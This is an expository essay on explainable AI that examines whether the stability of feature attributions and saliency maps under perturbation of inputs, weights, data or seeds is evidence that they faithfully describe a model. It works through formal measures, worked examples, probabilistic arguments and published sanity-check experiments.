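# Stability under perturbation as a proxy for the truth of an explanation

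## What it means for an explanation to be stable, and to be true

Machine-learning models turn inputs into outputs using learned numbers called weights, often many millions of them. Nobody can tell from reading the weights why a particular input led to a particular output. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain these outputs. An explanation here is a claim about why a model gave an output. It can be a set of scores for how much each input feature, such as a pixel, mattered, or an account of the model's internal parts. Researchers have invented many methods for producing explanations, but have had far more trouble determining which explanations are correct.

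A common way to check an explanation is to change something slightly, run the same method again and see how much the explanation changes. The less it changes, the more stable it is. Stability is easy to measure and sounds desirable, and people often treat a stable explanation as if it were true. Whether they should depends on exactly what "stable" and "true" mean.

### Models and attributions

For most purposes, a model is a function $f$. It takes an input $x$, which is a list of $d$ numbers such as pixel values or facts about a loan applicant, and returns a single score $f(x)$, such as the probability that the applicant will default. An attribution is an explanation that scores each input feature for its contribution to one output, so it is also a list of $d$ numbers. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write it as $\phi(f, x)$ in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

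The simplest attribution is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score rises when one feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) proposed drawing an image classifier's gradient as a picture, called a saliency map, which takes a single backward pass through the network to compute.

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to the model's internals. It makes copies of the input, switching off random parts of each, such as words in a text or patches of an image, and records the model's score on every copy. It then fits a small linear model to those scores, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of this local surrogate are the explanation. The user has to choose the number of copies, the number of features to keep and the width of the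 neighbourhood. Because the copies are random, two runs can give different explanations, though Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to that noise.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. A player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the winnings go up when that player joins the team, taken over every order in which the players could join one at a time. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) applied the idea to models under the name SHAP, with features as the players and the model's score as the winnings. Most models can't run with some of their inputs missing, so the user has to decide what to put in place of an absent feature, and different decisions give different values. Sarpong and Commey count four more such choices across attribution methods, including which input to compare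 against and which neighbourhood counts as local, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

Some explanations are lists of feature scores, but researchers who study the insides of networks often look for circuits. A circuit is a small subset of a network's parts that supposedly carries out one behaviour. One of these researchers' basic tools is ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of the input or the model to see what depends on it.

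### Faithful, plausible, true

The truth of an explanation is usually called faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful when it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They argue that faithfulness should be kept separate from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. To illustrate the difference, they imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People would do better at their task with this system, because highlighted punctuation looks senseless and would warn them off the wrong answers, but the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

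Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one can do harm. A judge who reads a convincing account of why a model rated a defendant likely to reoffend will assume it describes how the model actually produced the rating. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give in this situation.

They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and will be inaccurate somewhere. If the standard is perfection, a single counterexample is enough to disqualify any method. That seems right, and it applies to truth too. An explanation is true to the extent that its claim holds of the model.

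Whether an explanation is true of the model is a different question from whether it is true of the world. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, deliberately leaving out body mass index. They computed Shapley values in two ways. The "interventional" method fills in absent features without regard to the ones present. It gives body mass index a score of exactly zero, as it should, since the model never receives it. The "observational" method fills in absent features with values that are likely given the present ones. It gives body mass index some of the credit, because body mass index correlates with features the model uses.

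Whether interventional or observational values are more useful depends on the task. Chen and colleagues simulated loan applicants who want to lower their predicted risk of default. Resetting the features ranked highest by the interventional values lowered that risk far more than resetting those ranked highest by the observational values. In a second simulation, 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, and the observational values recovered more of those 40. So an attribution can be scientifically useful and still be unfaithful, because faithfulness depends only on whether the attribution is true of the model.

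### Why there is seldom an answer to check against

A classifier's guess about a photograph can be checked against the photograph, but checking an explanation against the model's reasoning would require already knowing that reasoning. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) identify this as a complication for all evaluation of explanations in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on the subject. Human judges can't solve the problem because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them. Judges rely instead on their view of what the model should depend on, which may differ from what it does depend on.

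Dembinsky and colleagues add that a strange-looking heat map may be an accurate picture of a flawed model or an inaccurate picture of a sound one. A sensible-looking map is no more reliable, since a bad method can make a flawed model look sound.

Researchers can try to get around this by planting the correct explanation in the data. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) uses synthetic images in which tetrominoes, the shapes from Tetris, distinguish the classes, and takes the tetrominoes as the correct explanation. This approach can fail when the data contain suppressor variables, which carry no information about the class on their own but help a model cancel noise in features that do. Suppose $x_1$ is a signal plus some noise and $x_2$ is the noise alone. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal perfectly, and the attribution $(1, -1)$ describes the model exactly.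 But the planted answer gives $x_2$ no importance, because $x_2$ alone carries no information about the class. Scoring explanations against the planted answer would therefore penalize the faithful one, because the planted answer primarily describes the data, not the model.

Explanations have to be judged by proxies because, as the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, nobody can observe the decision process directly. The thesis adds that the available proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

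Stability is the easiest proxy to test. It requires only a model, an explanation method and a source of small changes, with no labels, human judges or theory of how the model works. Stability also has some appeal in itself. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that an explanation valid at a point should stay roughly constant nearby, and that anyone using it to predict the model's behaviour around that point needs it to hold there. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, observe that users already assume the explanation of one case covers cases that look similar, and go wrong when it doesn't.

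Stability is now a standard criterion. Dembinsky and colleagues include it as "continuity" among their seven qualities, and others call it "robustness" or "sensitivity". Subhash and colleagues also find it under the name "fidelity", which most people use for faithfulness. Some researchers explicitly link stability to truth. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that reproducible and robust interpretability may ultimately yield faithfulness.

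### What can be perturbed

A "small change" may be a change to the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for a slight change to a photograph of a bull mastiff that would alter its saliency map as much as possible. The two photographs looked mostly identical, and the classifier gave the right breed almost the same probability for both (0.7308 and 0.7307), but the saliency maps were remarkably different.

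The perturbation may be a change to the model's weights. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a particular task, changes the weights and can leave correct predictions as they were. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) compared attribution maps for chest X-rays before and after fine-tuning, using only images that all three of their networks classified correctly both times. They measured the overlap between the earlier and later maps, where 1 is a perfect match. With the attribution method LayerCAM, InceptionV3 looked more stable than DenseNet201 (0.777 against 0.699). With Grad-CAM++, a related method, the order reversed (0.643 against 0.690). A claim that a model has stable explanations is therefore incomplete unless the attribution method is specified.

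The data used to find the explanation can also change. This matters most for explanations of a network's internals, which researchers usually derive from a sample of texts. Lee and colleagues cite a case involving sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler features. Researchers had found a feature for refusing requests by running the model on chat-formatted text, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text.

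Finally, one can perturb the method's own settings, including the random seed. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) varies only the seed. It runs each method 50 times on each data point, using 50 points from each of four datasets, and estimates how widely the scores spread.

If an explanation's scores differ between reruns on the same model and the same input, the method must be responsible. If they differ between neighbouring inputs, the method may be at fault, or the model may treat the two inputs differently.

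### The formulas

Most of the formal work concerns changes to the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola took their measure, the local Lipschitz ratio, from calculus. For all perturbations $\delta$ no larger than a radius $r$, it is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input:

$$\text{SENS}_{\text{LIPS}}(\phi, f, x, r) = \sup_{\|\delta\| \le r} \frac{\|\phi(f, x) - \phi(f, x + \delta)\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

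Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, prefer to drop the denominator. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in an attribution over all inputs within a given distance of the original:

$$\text{SENS}_{\text{MAX}}(\phi, f, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\phi(f, y) - \phi(f, x)\|$$

Max-sensitivity is at most $r$ times the Lipschitz ratio, and random sampling gives a robust estimate of max-sensitivity. Low values of either measure mean high stability, but there is no natural threshold for calling an explanation stable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that a reasonable value depends on the application, and they use their ratio only to compare methods.

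Yeh and colleagues pair max-sensitivity with a measure of truth, infidelity. Draw a random perturbation $I$ and subtract it from the input. The attribution amounts to a prediction that the score will fall by $I^{T}\phi(f, x)$, and the actual fall is $f(x) - f(x - I)$. Infidelity is the mean squared gap between the two:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^{T}\phi(f, x) - \left(f(x) - f(x - I)\right)\right)^2\right]$$

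An infidelity of zero is a perfect score. The measure requires a choice of perturbations, though, and Yeh and colleagues prove that the best explanation depends on that choice. If the perturbation $I$ is a vanishingly small change to one feature at a time, the gradient has the lowest possible infidelity. If $I$ switches off whole groups of features, with the right weighting of the groups, the best explanation is the one that yields the Shapley values.

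An explanation that is the same for every input has the lowest possible sensitivity. Yeh and colleagues call such an explanation vacuous, so they don't recommend minimizing sensitivity. They do show that moderate smoothing (averaging an explanation over many perturbed copies of the input) can lower both sensitivity and infidelity under conditions stated in their theorems.

### A worked example

Take the model $f(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2$, and let the perturbations $I_1$ and $I_2$ be independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$.

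The gradient is $(3, -2)$ at every input, so its max-sensitivity is 0. Its infidelity is also 0, because the score falls by $3I_1 - 2I_2$, as the gradient predicts.

Now take a "method" that returns $(1, 0)$ whatever the input and whatever the model. Its max-sensitivity is also 0. It predicts a fall of $I_1$, which misses the actual fall by

$$I_1 - (3I_1 - 2I_2) = -2I_1 + 2I_2$$

The mean square of this gap is $4\sigma^2 + 4\sigma^2 = 8\sigma^2$, since the cross term averages to zero. The fixed answer $(1, 0)$ gives $x_1$ the wrong importance and $x_2$ none, yet max-sensitivity does not distinguish it from the gradient. Perturbing the weights, the data or the seed would not reveal the error either, because the fixed answer would stay the same, while the gradient would change with the weights.

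An explanation can also be accurate but unstable. A third method could return $(3 + 0.1\sin(1000x_1), -2)$. At the origin this is $(3, -2)$, with infidelity 0, and elsewhere its infidelity is at most $0.01\sigma^2$. But its max-sensitivity at the origin is 0.1 for any radius of 0.01 or more, and its Lipschitz ratio is 100, so it is less stable than $(1, 0)$ by both measures.

Instability doesn't have to come from a contrived wobble, either. Chen and colleagues give the interventional Shapley values of a linear model as the slope times the distance from the average, $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. If both averages are zero, the values here are $(3x_1, -2x_2)$. These values correctly describe how far each feature has moved the score from its average, and their max-sensitivity is $3r$ because each feature's contribution changes as the feature changes.

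It is therefore a little surprising that *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) adds stability and faithfulness together. Its proposed "Trust Score" is $\alpha R + \beta F$, where $R$ measures stability, $F$ measures fidelity and the weights sum to 1. An explanation that never changes has $R = 1$, so if $\alpha$ is one half, the answer $(1, 0)$ gets 0.5 from stability alone, whatever the model computes.

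### When measures of faithfulness disagree

Stability is meant to stand in for the faithfulness of an explanation, but faithfulness has many measures, and infidelity is only one of them. Two others rely on ablating the input. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when only the features that the explanation picks out remain; a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when those features are deleted; a large fall is good. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

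The proof is a small example. A model has four on/off features and gives a score of 20 when all of them are on. Switching off each feature alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. There are three candidate attributions for the score, and sufficiency and comprehensiveness are measured using the two top-scoring features in each.

| Attribution | Features picked out | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
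|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is the best on exactly one measure. The one that reports each single-feature effect exactly, (12, 3, 2, 1), is the worst on the other two because the features interact. Switching off feature 3 alone lowers the score by 2 points and switching off feature 4 alone lowers it by 1, but switching off both lowers it by 19.

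Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". Everyone agrees that an explanation has to match the model's behaviour, but a list of scores could mean that the model's score will change by these amounts, that the output depends on the top features, or that the top features are enough to produce it. They reject two other diagnoses, that the measures are imperfect instruments for a single quantity and that researchers hold rival concepts of faithfulness. Their case against the first is convincing, since every number in the table is exact, but their case against the second is weaker. They study only measures that compare a model's scores on different inputs, which excludes anyone who thinks faithfulness concerns the model's internal computation, such as those who test for causal abstraction (whether a simple causal model correctly predicts the effects of interventions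 on the network).

Lenders in the United States who refuse credit must state their principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the model's risk score by 4, though neither raises it alone. A past delinquency adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the reasons on the notice. A method could return either pair of reasons with complete stability. Which pair the applicant should receive depends on what counts as a "reason".

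## The argument from stability to truth, premise by premise

Suppose a lender has decided what it means by a "reason" and has chosen an attribution method to match. It still has no record of the model's reasoning to check the answers against. So it changes each application slightly, finds that the method names the same reasons as before, and concludes that the reasons are probably right. Written out in full, the argument runs:

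1. The model treats nearby inputs alike.
2. A faithful explanation depends only on how the model treats the input.
3. So faithful explanations of nearby inputs are alike.
4. False explanations tend to vary between nearby inputs.
5. So stability is evidence of faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg found something close to premises 1 to 3 behind much of the research on faithfulness. They call it the prediction assumption, which is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs exactly when its reasoning is similar. It follows that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. They think the assumption is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, since one counterexample is enough to disprove it, but proving it would require checking a huge number of inputs, or even all of them.

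Checking all of them wouldn't be enough either. The earlier model $f(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ has Shapley values of $(3x_1, -2x_2)$ when both features average zero. A method that swaps these two scores, giving each feature the other's, is wrong almost everywhere. But swapping doesn't change the distance between any two attributions, so max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz ratio are the same for both methods at every input.

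### How far premises 1 to 3 go

Premise 1, that the model treats nearby inputs alike, can mean that the model gives them similar scores, which anyone can check, or that it reaches those scores in a similar way, which the argument depends on. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used LIME and SHAP to explain two classifiers of points on a plane. The explanations were stable for a linear classifier, but for a small neural network they varied considerably between some neighbouring points. Measuring stability can't show whether the methods or the network caused the variation.

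Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise this difficulty themselves. They imagine an image classifier that relies partly on the object and partly on background noise, where the noise that matters differs from image to image. They think an explanation should probably include the noise if its purpose is to debug the model. In that case, premise 1 is false for this classifier, and a faithful explanation of it will be unstable.

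Where premise 1 does hold, the argument gives a definite result. Say that the true explanation moves by at most $\delta$ between two nearby inputs $x$ and $y$, and that the method's explanation $\phi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one at both. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(y)\| \le \delta + 2\varepsilon$$

So if the method's explanation changes by $m$, its error must be at least $(m - \delta)/2$ at one of the two inputs. The attribution $(3 + 0.1\sin(1000x_1), -2)$ changes by up to 0.2 while the true gradient stays constant, so its error must be at least 0.1 at some input.

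For a perfectly stable explanation, $m$ is zero, so the lower limit on the error is zero or less. Every explanation satisfies that limit, however wrong it is. There is no corresponding upper limit. Even the lower limit is hard to use in practice, because $\delta$ depends on the model's hidden reasoning.

Premises 1 to 3 therefore show at most that stability is necessary for faithfulness. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) call stability a "practical proxy", reasoning that an interpretation that changes dramatically under small perturbations is unlikely to be right. This is a reason to distrust unstable explanations, but a reason to trust stable ones also requires premise 4, that false explanations tend to vary.

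### The best case for the view

Some explanations are claims about a whole neighbourhood of inputs. A LIME explanation, for example, is a claim that the model behaves roughly like a certain linear function around $x$. If the method gives a very different linear function for a close neighbour of $x$, the two claims conflict and at least one of them is wrong. Some stability is therefore part of what such an explanation means, and this is the best way to read Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's demand that an explanation stay roughly constant nearby. Stability doesn't show that the explanations are true, however, because two consistent claims can both be false.

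Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, went further and designed models for which stability and truth really do go together. In the simplest version the model computes $f(x) = \theta(x)^{T}x$. A neural network works out a fresh set of coefficients $\theta(x)$ for each input, and those coefficients are the explanation. By the product rule, the gradient of the model is

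$$\nabla f(x) = \theta(x) + J_\theta(x)^{T}x$$

where $J_\theta(x)$ holds the rates at which the coefficients change as the input changes. If the coefficients barely change around $x$, the last term almost vanishes and the coefficients almost equal the gradient. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola train the model with a penalty on the gap between the two.

In this design, a stable explanation is also a true one, at least if truth means matching the gradient. This holds because the coefficients are part of the model. LIME's coefficients are separate from the model it explains, so no such equation links its stability to its accuracy. Even for their own design, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola list faithfulness and stability as separate requirements. They test faithfulness by removing features and comparing the effect on the prediction with the features' scores.

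Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, proposed stability as a criterion of faithfulness for language models. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so they replaced words with synonyms. They kept only rewritten texts to which the model gave almost the same score as the original, and searched for the one that most changed the explanation's ranking of the words. Their stability score is the correlation between the old ranking and the new one, which is 1 if the order is unchanged and −1 if it is reversed. Holding the model's score steady is a sensible way to try to secure premise 1, but Yin and colleagues concede that it would take further analysis to tell whether the model or the explanation method causes low stability.

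Some of their results support the idea that false explanations vary. They tested two kinds of network on three datasets. Explanations made of random numbers had stability scores between −0.24 and −0.39, while every real method scored above zero. They also modified a standard method, the gradient multiplied by the input, by replacing the gradient with several small steps in the direction that lowers the model's score. The new version was more stable in five of the six comparisons. It was also more faithful in all six, as measured by how far the model's score fell when its top-ranked words were deleted.

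Other results fit less well. The table gives scores for one of the networks, which sorted news articles into world news and business. Comprehensiveness again measures how far the model's score falls when the top-ranked words are removed. The last column gives the size of the smallest change to the network's representation of those words that flips its answer. If the words matter, a small change should be enough.

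| Method | Stability (high is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Change needed to flip the answer (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | −0.378 | 0.062 | 13.712 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.812 | 0.061 | 10.485 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.815 | 0.657 | 12.608 |
| LIME | 0.292 | 0.591 | 11.915 |

Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one, is almost exactly as stable as the size of the gradient. Yet deleting the words picked out by integrated gradients has the largest effect in the table, while deleting those picked out by the size of the gradient has no more effect than deleting words at random. This does not by itself show that the size of the gradient is false, because it ignores sign and so also picks out words that count against the model's answer, and deleting those need not lower the score. It also does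 best in the last column. But the stability scores don't separate these two methods, whichever of the two tests one prefers. LIME is a harder case for the view, because on a dataset of Yelp reviews, with the other network, it had the highest comprehensiveness of any method (0.511) and a stability score of 0.002.

Lee and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that a robust interpretation should help researchers uncover the causally faithful one, even when nobody has specified exactly which behaviour to look for, because whatever several robust interpretations have in common is likely to be real. In support, they cite Yin and colleagues as showing that robustness is quite effective. That reading seems generous, since Yin and colleagues found that a method they had designed with robustness in mind did best on the two tests of robustness, and that conclusions about faithfulness depended heavily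 on the test used.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which stability cannot decide between two explanations. A model translating an English sentence about a doctor into Spanish has to choose a gender, and it chooses the masculine. Researchers find a neuron that drives the choice. If every doctor in the training data was a man and every man was a doctor, "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" fit the data equally well, and both will keep fitting however often the researchers repeat the analysis on similar sentences. Only the first explanation would mean that the model infers gender from profession. To tell the two apart, the researchers need sentences unlike the training data, such as ones about women who are doctors. Lee and colleagues therefore call reproducibility necessary but not sufficient, and also want interpretations to predict what a model will do on unfamiliar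 inputs.

### Random and systematic error

The false reading of the neuron is stable because it is wrong in the same way every time. Psychologists and education researchers have long dealt with this problem in their tests. In measurement theory, a test is reliable if repeating it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it should. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) gives the standard account, in which random errors affect reliability and systematic errors affect validity.

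A single attribution score can be written as $t + b + e$, where $t$ is the true value, $b$ is a bias that is the same on every run, and $e$ is random error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The score's mean squared error is $b^2 + \sigma^2$. But the bias cancels in the gap between two independent runs, which is $e_1 - e_2$ and has mean square $2\sigma^2$.

Suppose one method has no bias and $\sigma = 1$. Its mean squared error is 1 and the mean squared gap between runs is 2. A biased method with $b = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ has a mean squared error of 4.01 and a gap of 0.02. The biased method is a hundred times as stable as measured by the gap, but it has about four times the error.

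Premise 4 assumes that most errors in explanations are random. Yin and colleagues' random numbers fit this assumption, but nobody would offer random numbers as an explanation. A real method is more likely to go wrong because someone chose an unsuitable reference input, or a poor way of filling in absent features, and used it throughout, so the errors tend to repeat.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied the concepts of reliability and validity to image explanations. They note that a valid measure must be reliable, but a reliable one need not be valid. They tested the metrics that researchers use to grade saliency maps for faithfulness. Treating each image as an examiner and each saliency method as a test, they checked whether a metric ranked the methods consistently across images. They found that the metrics could be unreliable, which makes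 it harder to use them to measure how often stable explanations are faithful.

The study left out test–retest reliability, which is the consistency of results when the same test is given twice. Its saliency methods were deterministic, so a second run on the same image and network had to give the same map. Because determinism guarantees this stability, it is no evidence that the explanation is true.

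The rule that a valid measure must be reliable also assumes that the thing being measured stays the same. A pupil knows about as much algebra on Tuesday as on Monday, so a good test should give similar marks on both days. But two different inputs to a model are more like two different pupils, and a good test may well give different pupils different marks.

The word "reliable" probably makes all this harder to notice, since in ordinary English it means that one can trust something. Gan and colleagues use "reliability" for closeness to the true interpretation. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, use it for stability. Their Explanation Reliability Index is

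$$\text{ERI}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta(x)}$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the average change in the explanation under small, realistic changes to the input, the model or the data. They say clearly that the index complements tests of faithfulness and causal analysis and does not replace them.

Their title is less careful, because it leaves out explanations that are neither reliable in the everyday sense nor noisy. The index gives a perfect score of 1 to any fixed answer, such as $(1, 0)$. In their experiments, mutual information was among the measures that scored consistently higher than the gradient-based and Shapley-based methods. Mutual information measures how strongly an input feature and the output are associated across a whole dataset. Sengupta and colleagues class it as a "non-explanatory" baseline because it doesn't explain any particular output.

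### What a stable result is worth

How far a stable result should raise one's confidence in an explanation depends on how much more often true explanations are stable than false ones. Bayes' theorem makes this exact. Counting an explanation as "true" if it is faithful enough for the purpose at hand,

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{stable})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{stable})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{stable} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{stable} \mid \text{false})}$$

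The last fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the stability test doesn't change the odds that the explanation is true. The table starts from even odds and shows the result for three pairs of made-up likelihoods.

| Chance that a true explanation is stable | Chance that a false explanation is stable | Probability of truth after a stable result | Probability of truth after an unstable result |
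|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.83 |

People who treat stability as a sign of truth must be assuming something like the top row. If most false explanations are stable too, as in the middle row, a stable result barely raises the probability that an explanation is true. An unstable result is still evidence against the explanation in that case, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that the prediction assumption is better at disproving faithfulness than proving it.

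In the bottom row, stability counts against the explanation. This can happen when the model treats neighbouring inputs differently, as the image classifier with shifting background noise does. A true explanation of that classifier would often change from one image to the next, while a method that overlooked the noise would keep giving the same explanation.

Suppose premises 1 to 3 held without exception, so that every true explanation was stable. If an explanation initially had even odds of being true, finding it stable would raise that probability to $1/(1 + q)$, where $q$ is the chance that a false explanation is stable. If $q$ is 0.8, the probability is 0.56. Premises 1 to 3 don't limit $q$, so the inference depends on premise 4 alone.

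More testing doesn't solve the problem. Suppose again that true explanations always pass. Suppose also that half the false ones are noisy and have a 0.1 chance of passing each test, independently, and that the other half are biased and always pass. From even odds, the probability of truth is 0.65 after one pass and 0.66 after two. Two tests catch nearly all the noisy explanations, but the probability can never rise above two thirds because the biased ones still pass.

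The value of $q$ also depends on how the explanations were produced. If developers choose or tune their methods to be stable, their false explanations will be stable too. This applies to the method that Yin and colleagues designed with robustness in mind. There is nothing wrong with designing for stability, but the resulting stability score is weaker evidence of truth than the same score from a method not designed for it.

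Nobody has a general estimate of $q$, because getting one would take a large, representative collection of explanations known to be false. Some evidence suggests that $q$ can be high. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) cites earlier findings that several popular attribution methods give unchanged explanations even when researchers randomise the model.

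### When the explanation is about the world

Stability may matter more to someone who wants to learn about the world than to someone who wants to learn about one model. Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, argues that robustness is desirable to the extent that one is looking for real patterns in the world. An accurate account of a model is enough to check that its outputs agree with its own mathematics, even if the account isn't robust. Hancox-Li adds that debugging often includes improving the model, and that engineers need to know about real patterns when they decide which features to build or what data to collect.

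One of Hancox-Li's examples concerns models that predict whether offenders will reoffend. Researchers found many models with nearly equal accuracy, and those that relied more on race relied less on criminal history. So an explanation that is true of one of these models may not hold for the others, but that lack of robustness doesn't make it less faithful to the model it explains.

Hancox-Li's use of "robustness" shifts, though. The paper begins with robustness to slight perturbations of the input. It then defines a robust explanation as one that several at least partly independent methods produce, following a tradition in the philosophy of science that goes back to the biologist Richard Levins. This definition is about agreement between methods, which is different from stability. But the paper's first example of a robustness failure is about stability again. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found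 that LIME and SHAP explanations change when the input changes slightly.

Hancox-Li's main argument depends on the methods being independent. If three independent methods each have a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8 per cent. But three runs of one method on neighbouring inputs share all its assumptions. If the method's 20 per cent chance of error comes from a bad assumption, the chance that all three runs are wrong is still about 20 per cent.

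Hancox-Li has other reasons for caring about small changes to the input, and two of them are good if the aim is to understand the world. First, instruments have limited precision, so an explanation that changes within the margin of measurement error is an unreliable basis for a claim about the thing measured. Second, similar phenomena normally have similar explanations, except in a few chaotic systems. Hancox-Li also expects the model to process neighbouring inputs in similar ways, especially when they lead to the same output, but this repeats premise 1 and is no better supported here.

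Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that someone who wants to understand both the model and the phenomenon it models may need explanations that are even more robust than the model. That may be true, but an explanation that is more stable than the model's reasoning must leave out something the model does, which makes it less faithful.

Even for claims about the world, the choice of what to perturb matters a great deal. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi (2026), in *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable*, used models to explain maize yields from 16 environmental conditions, such as heat and water availability. They compared explanations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two explanations point in the same direction. For average yield, explanations built from past years closely matched those for the following year, with a median similarity of 0.83.

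They also explained how the effect of genetic differences on yield depends on the environment. When they resampled the data within one period, these explanations were highly reproducible, with similarities of 0.77 to 0.95. But explanations from past years had a similarity of only 0.01 to 0.36 to those from the next year, for target years 2020 to 2023. The explanations may have been right about the years they came from, since the relationship itself could have changed, but they would still have misled a plant breeder choosing varieties for the next season.

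## Stable explanations that are wrong

The fixed answer $(1, 0)$ is one exception to premise 4, that false explanations tend to vary. Shah and colleagues use a similar explanation, one that ignores the input, to show that "stability does not imply fidelity" (faithfulness).

If a method produced the same picture for every photograph, its users would notice at once. They could exclude such methods by requiring explanations of clearly different inputs to differ, but plenty of false explanations meet that requirement.

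### The edge detector

An edge detector is an old image-processing tool that marks the places where brightness changes sharply. For a row of pixels, a simple version gives each pixel the score

$$E(x)_i = |x_{i+1} - x_i|$$

Different photographs have different edges, so the edge detector $E$ satisfies the rule. It is also stable, because its scores change by at most $2r$ when the photograph changes by a distance $r$. The correct Shapley values of $f(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ have a max-sensitivity of $3r$, so by that measure $E$ does better than a true explanation, even though its formula doesn't contain the model.

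Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that edge detectors produce pictures strikingly similar to the output of some popular saliency methods. They warn that this invites confirmation bias, because the edges in a photograph often coincide with the object the classifier is supposed to recognise. For example, someone who expects a bird classifier to rely on beaks will see an outlined beak and take it as confirmation.

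To expose an edge detector, one has to keep the photograph and change the model. Say that the true explanations of two models differ by $D$ at the same input, and that the method's explanations of them differ by $m$. By the triangle inequality, the method's error on at least one of the models must be at least

$$\frac{D - m}{2}$$

An edge detector ignores the model's weights, so it has $m = 0$. The model $3x_1 - 2x_2$ and its negative have gradients $(3, -2)$ and $(-3, 2)$, so the distance $D$ between them is about 7.2. Any method that ignores the weights must therefore differ from the gradient of at least one of these models by at least 3.6.

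A faithful explanation of a model has to change when the model changes. Stability tests that perturb the input can't check this, because they keep the model fixed.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into two experiments. In the first, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output and continuing until nothing the network had learned was left. After each step they recomputed the saliency map for the same image and compared it with the original. They also randomised layers one at a time, leaving the others as they were.

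In the second experiment, they trained a new network on the same images with the labels shuffled. Shuffled labels have nothing to do with what the images show, so the network can only memorise them. Its maps should look different from those of a network that learned the real labels.

They compared maps by the rank correlation between the pixels' scores, the directions of the edges, and the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures patch by patch, and is 1 for identical pictures.

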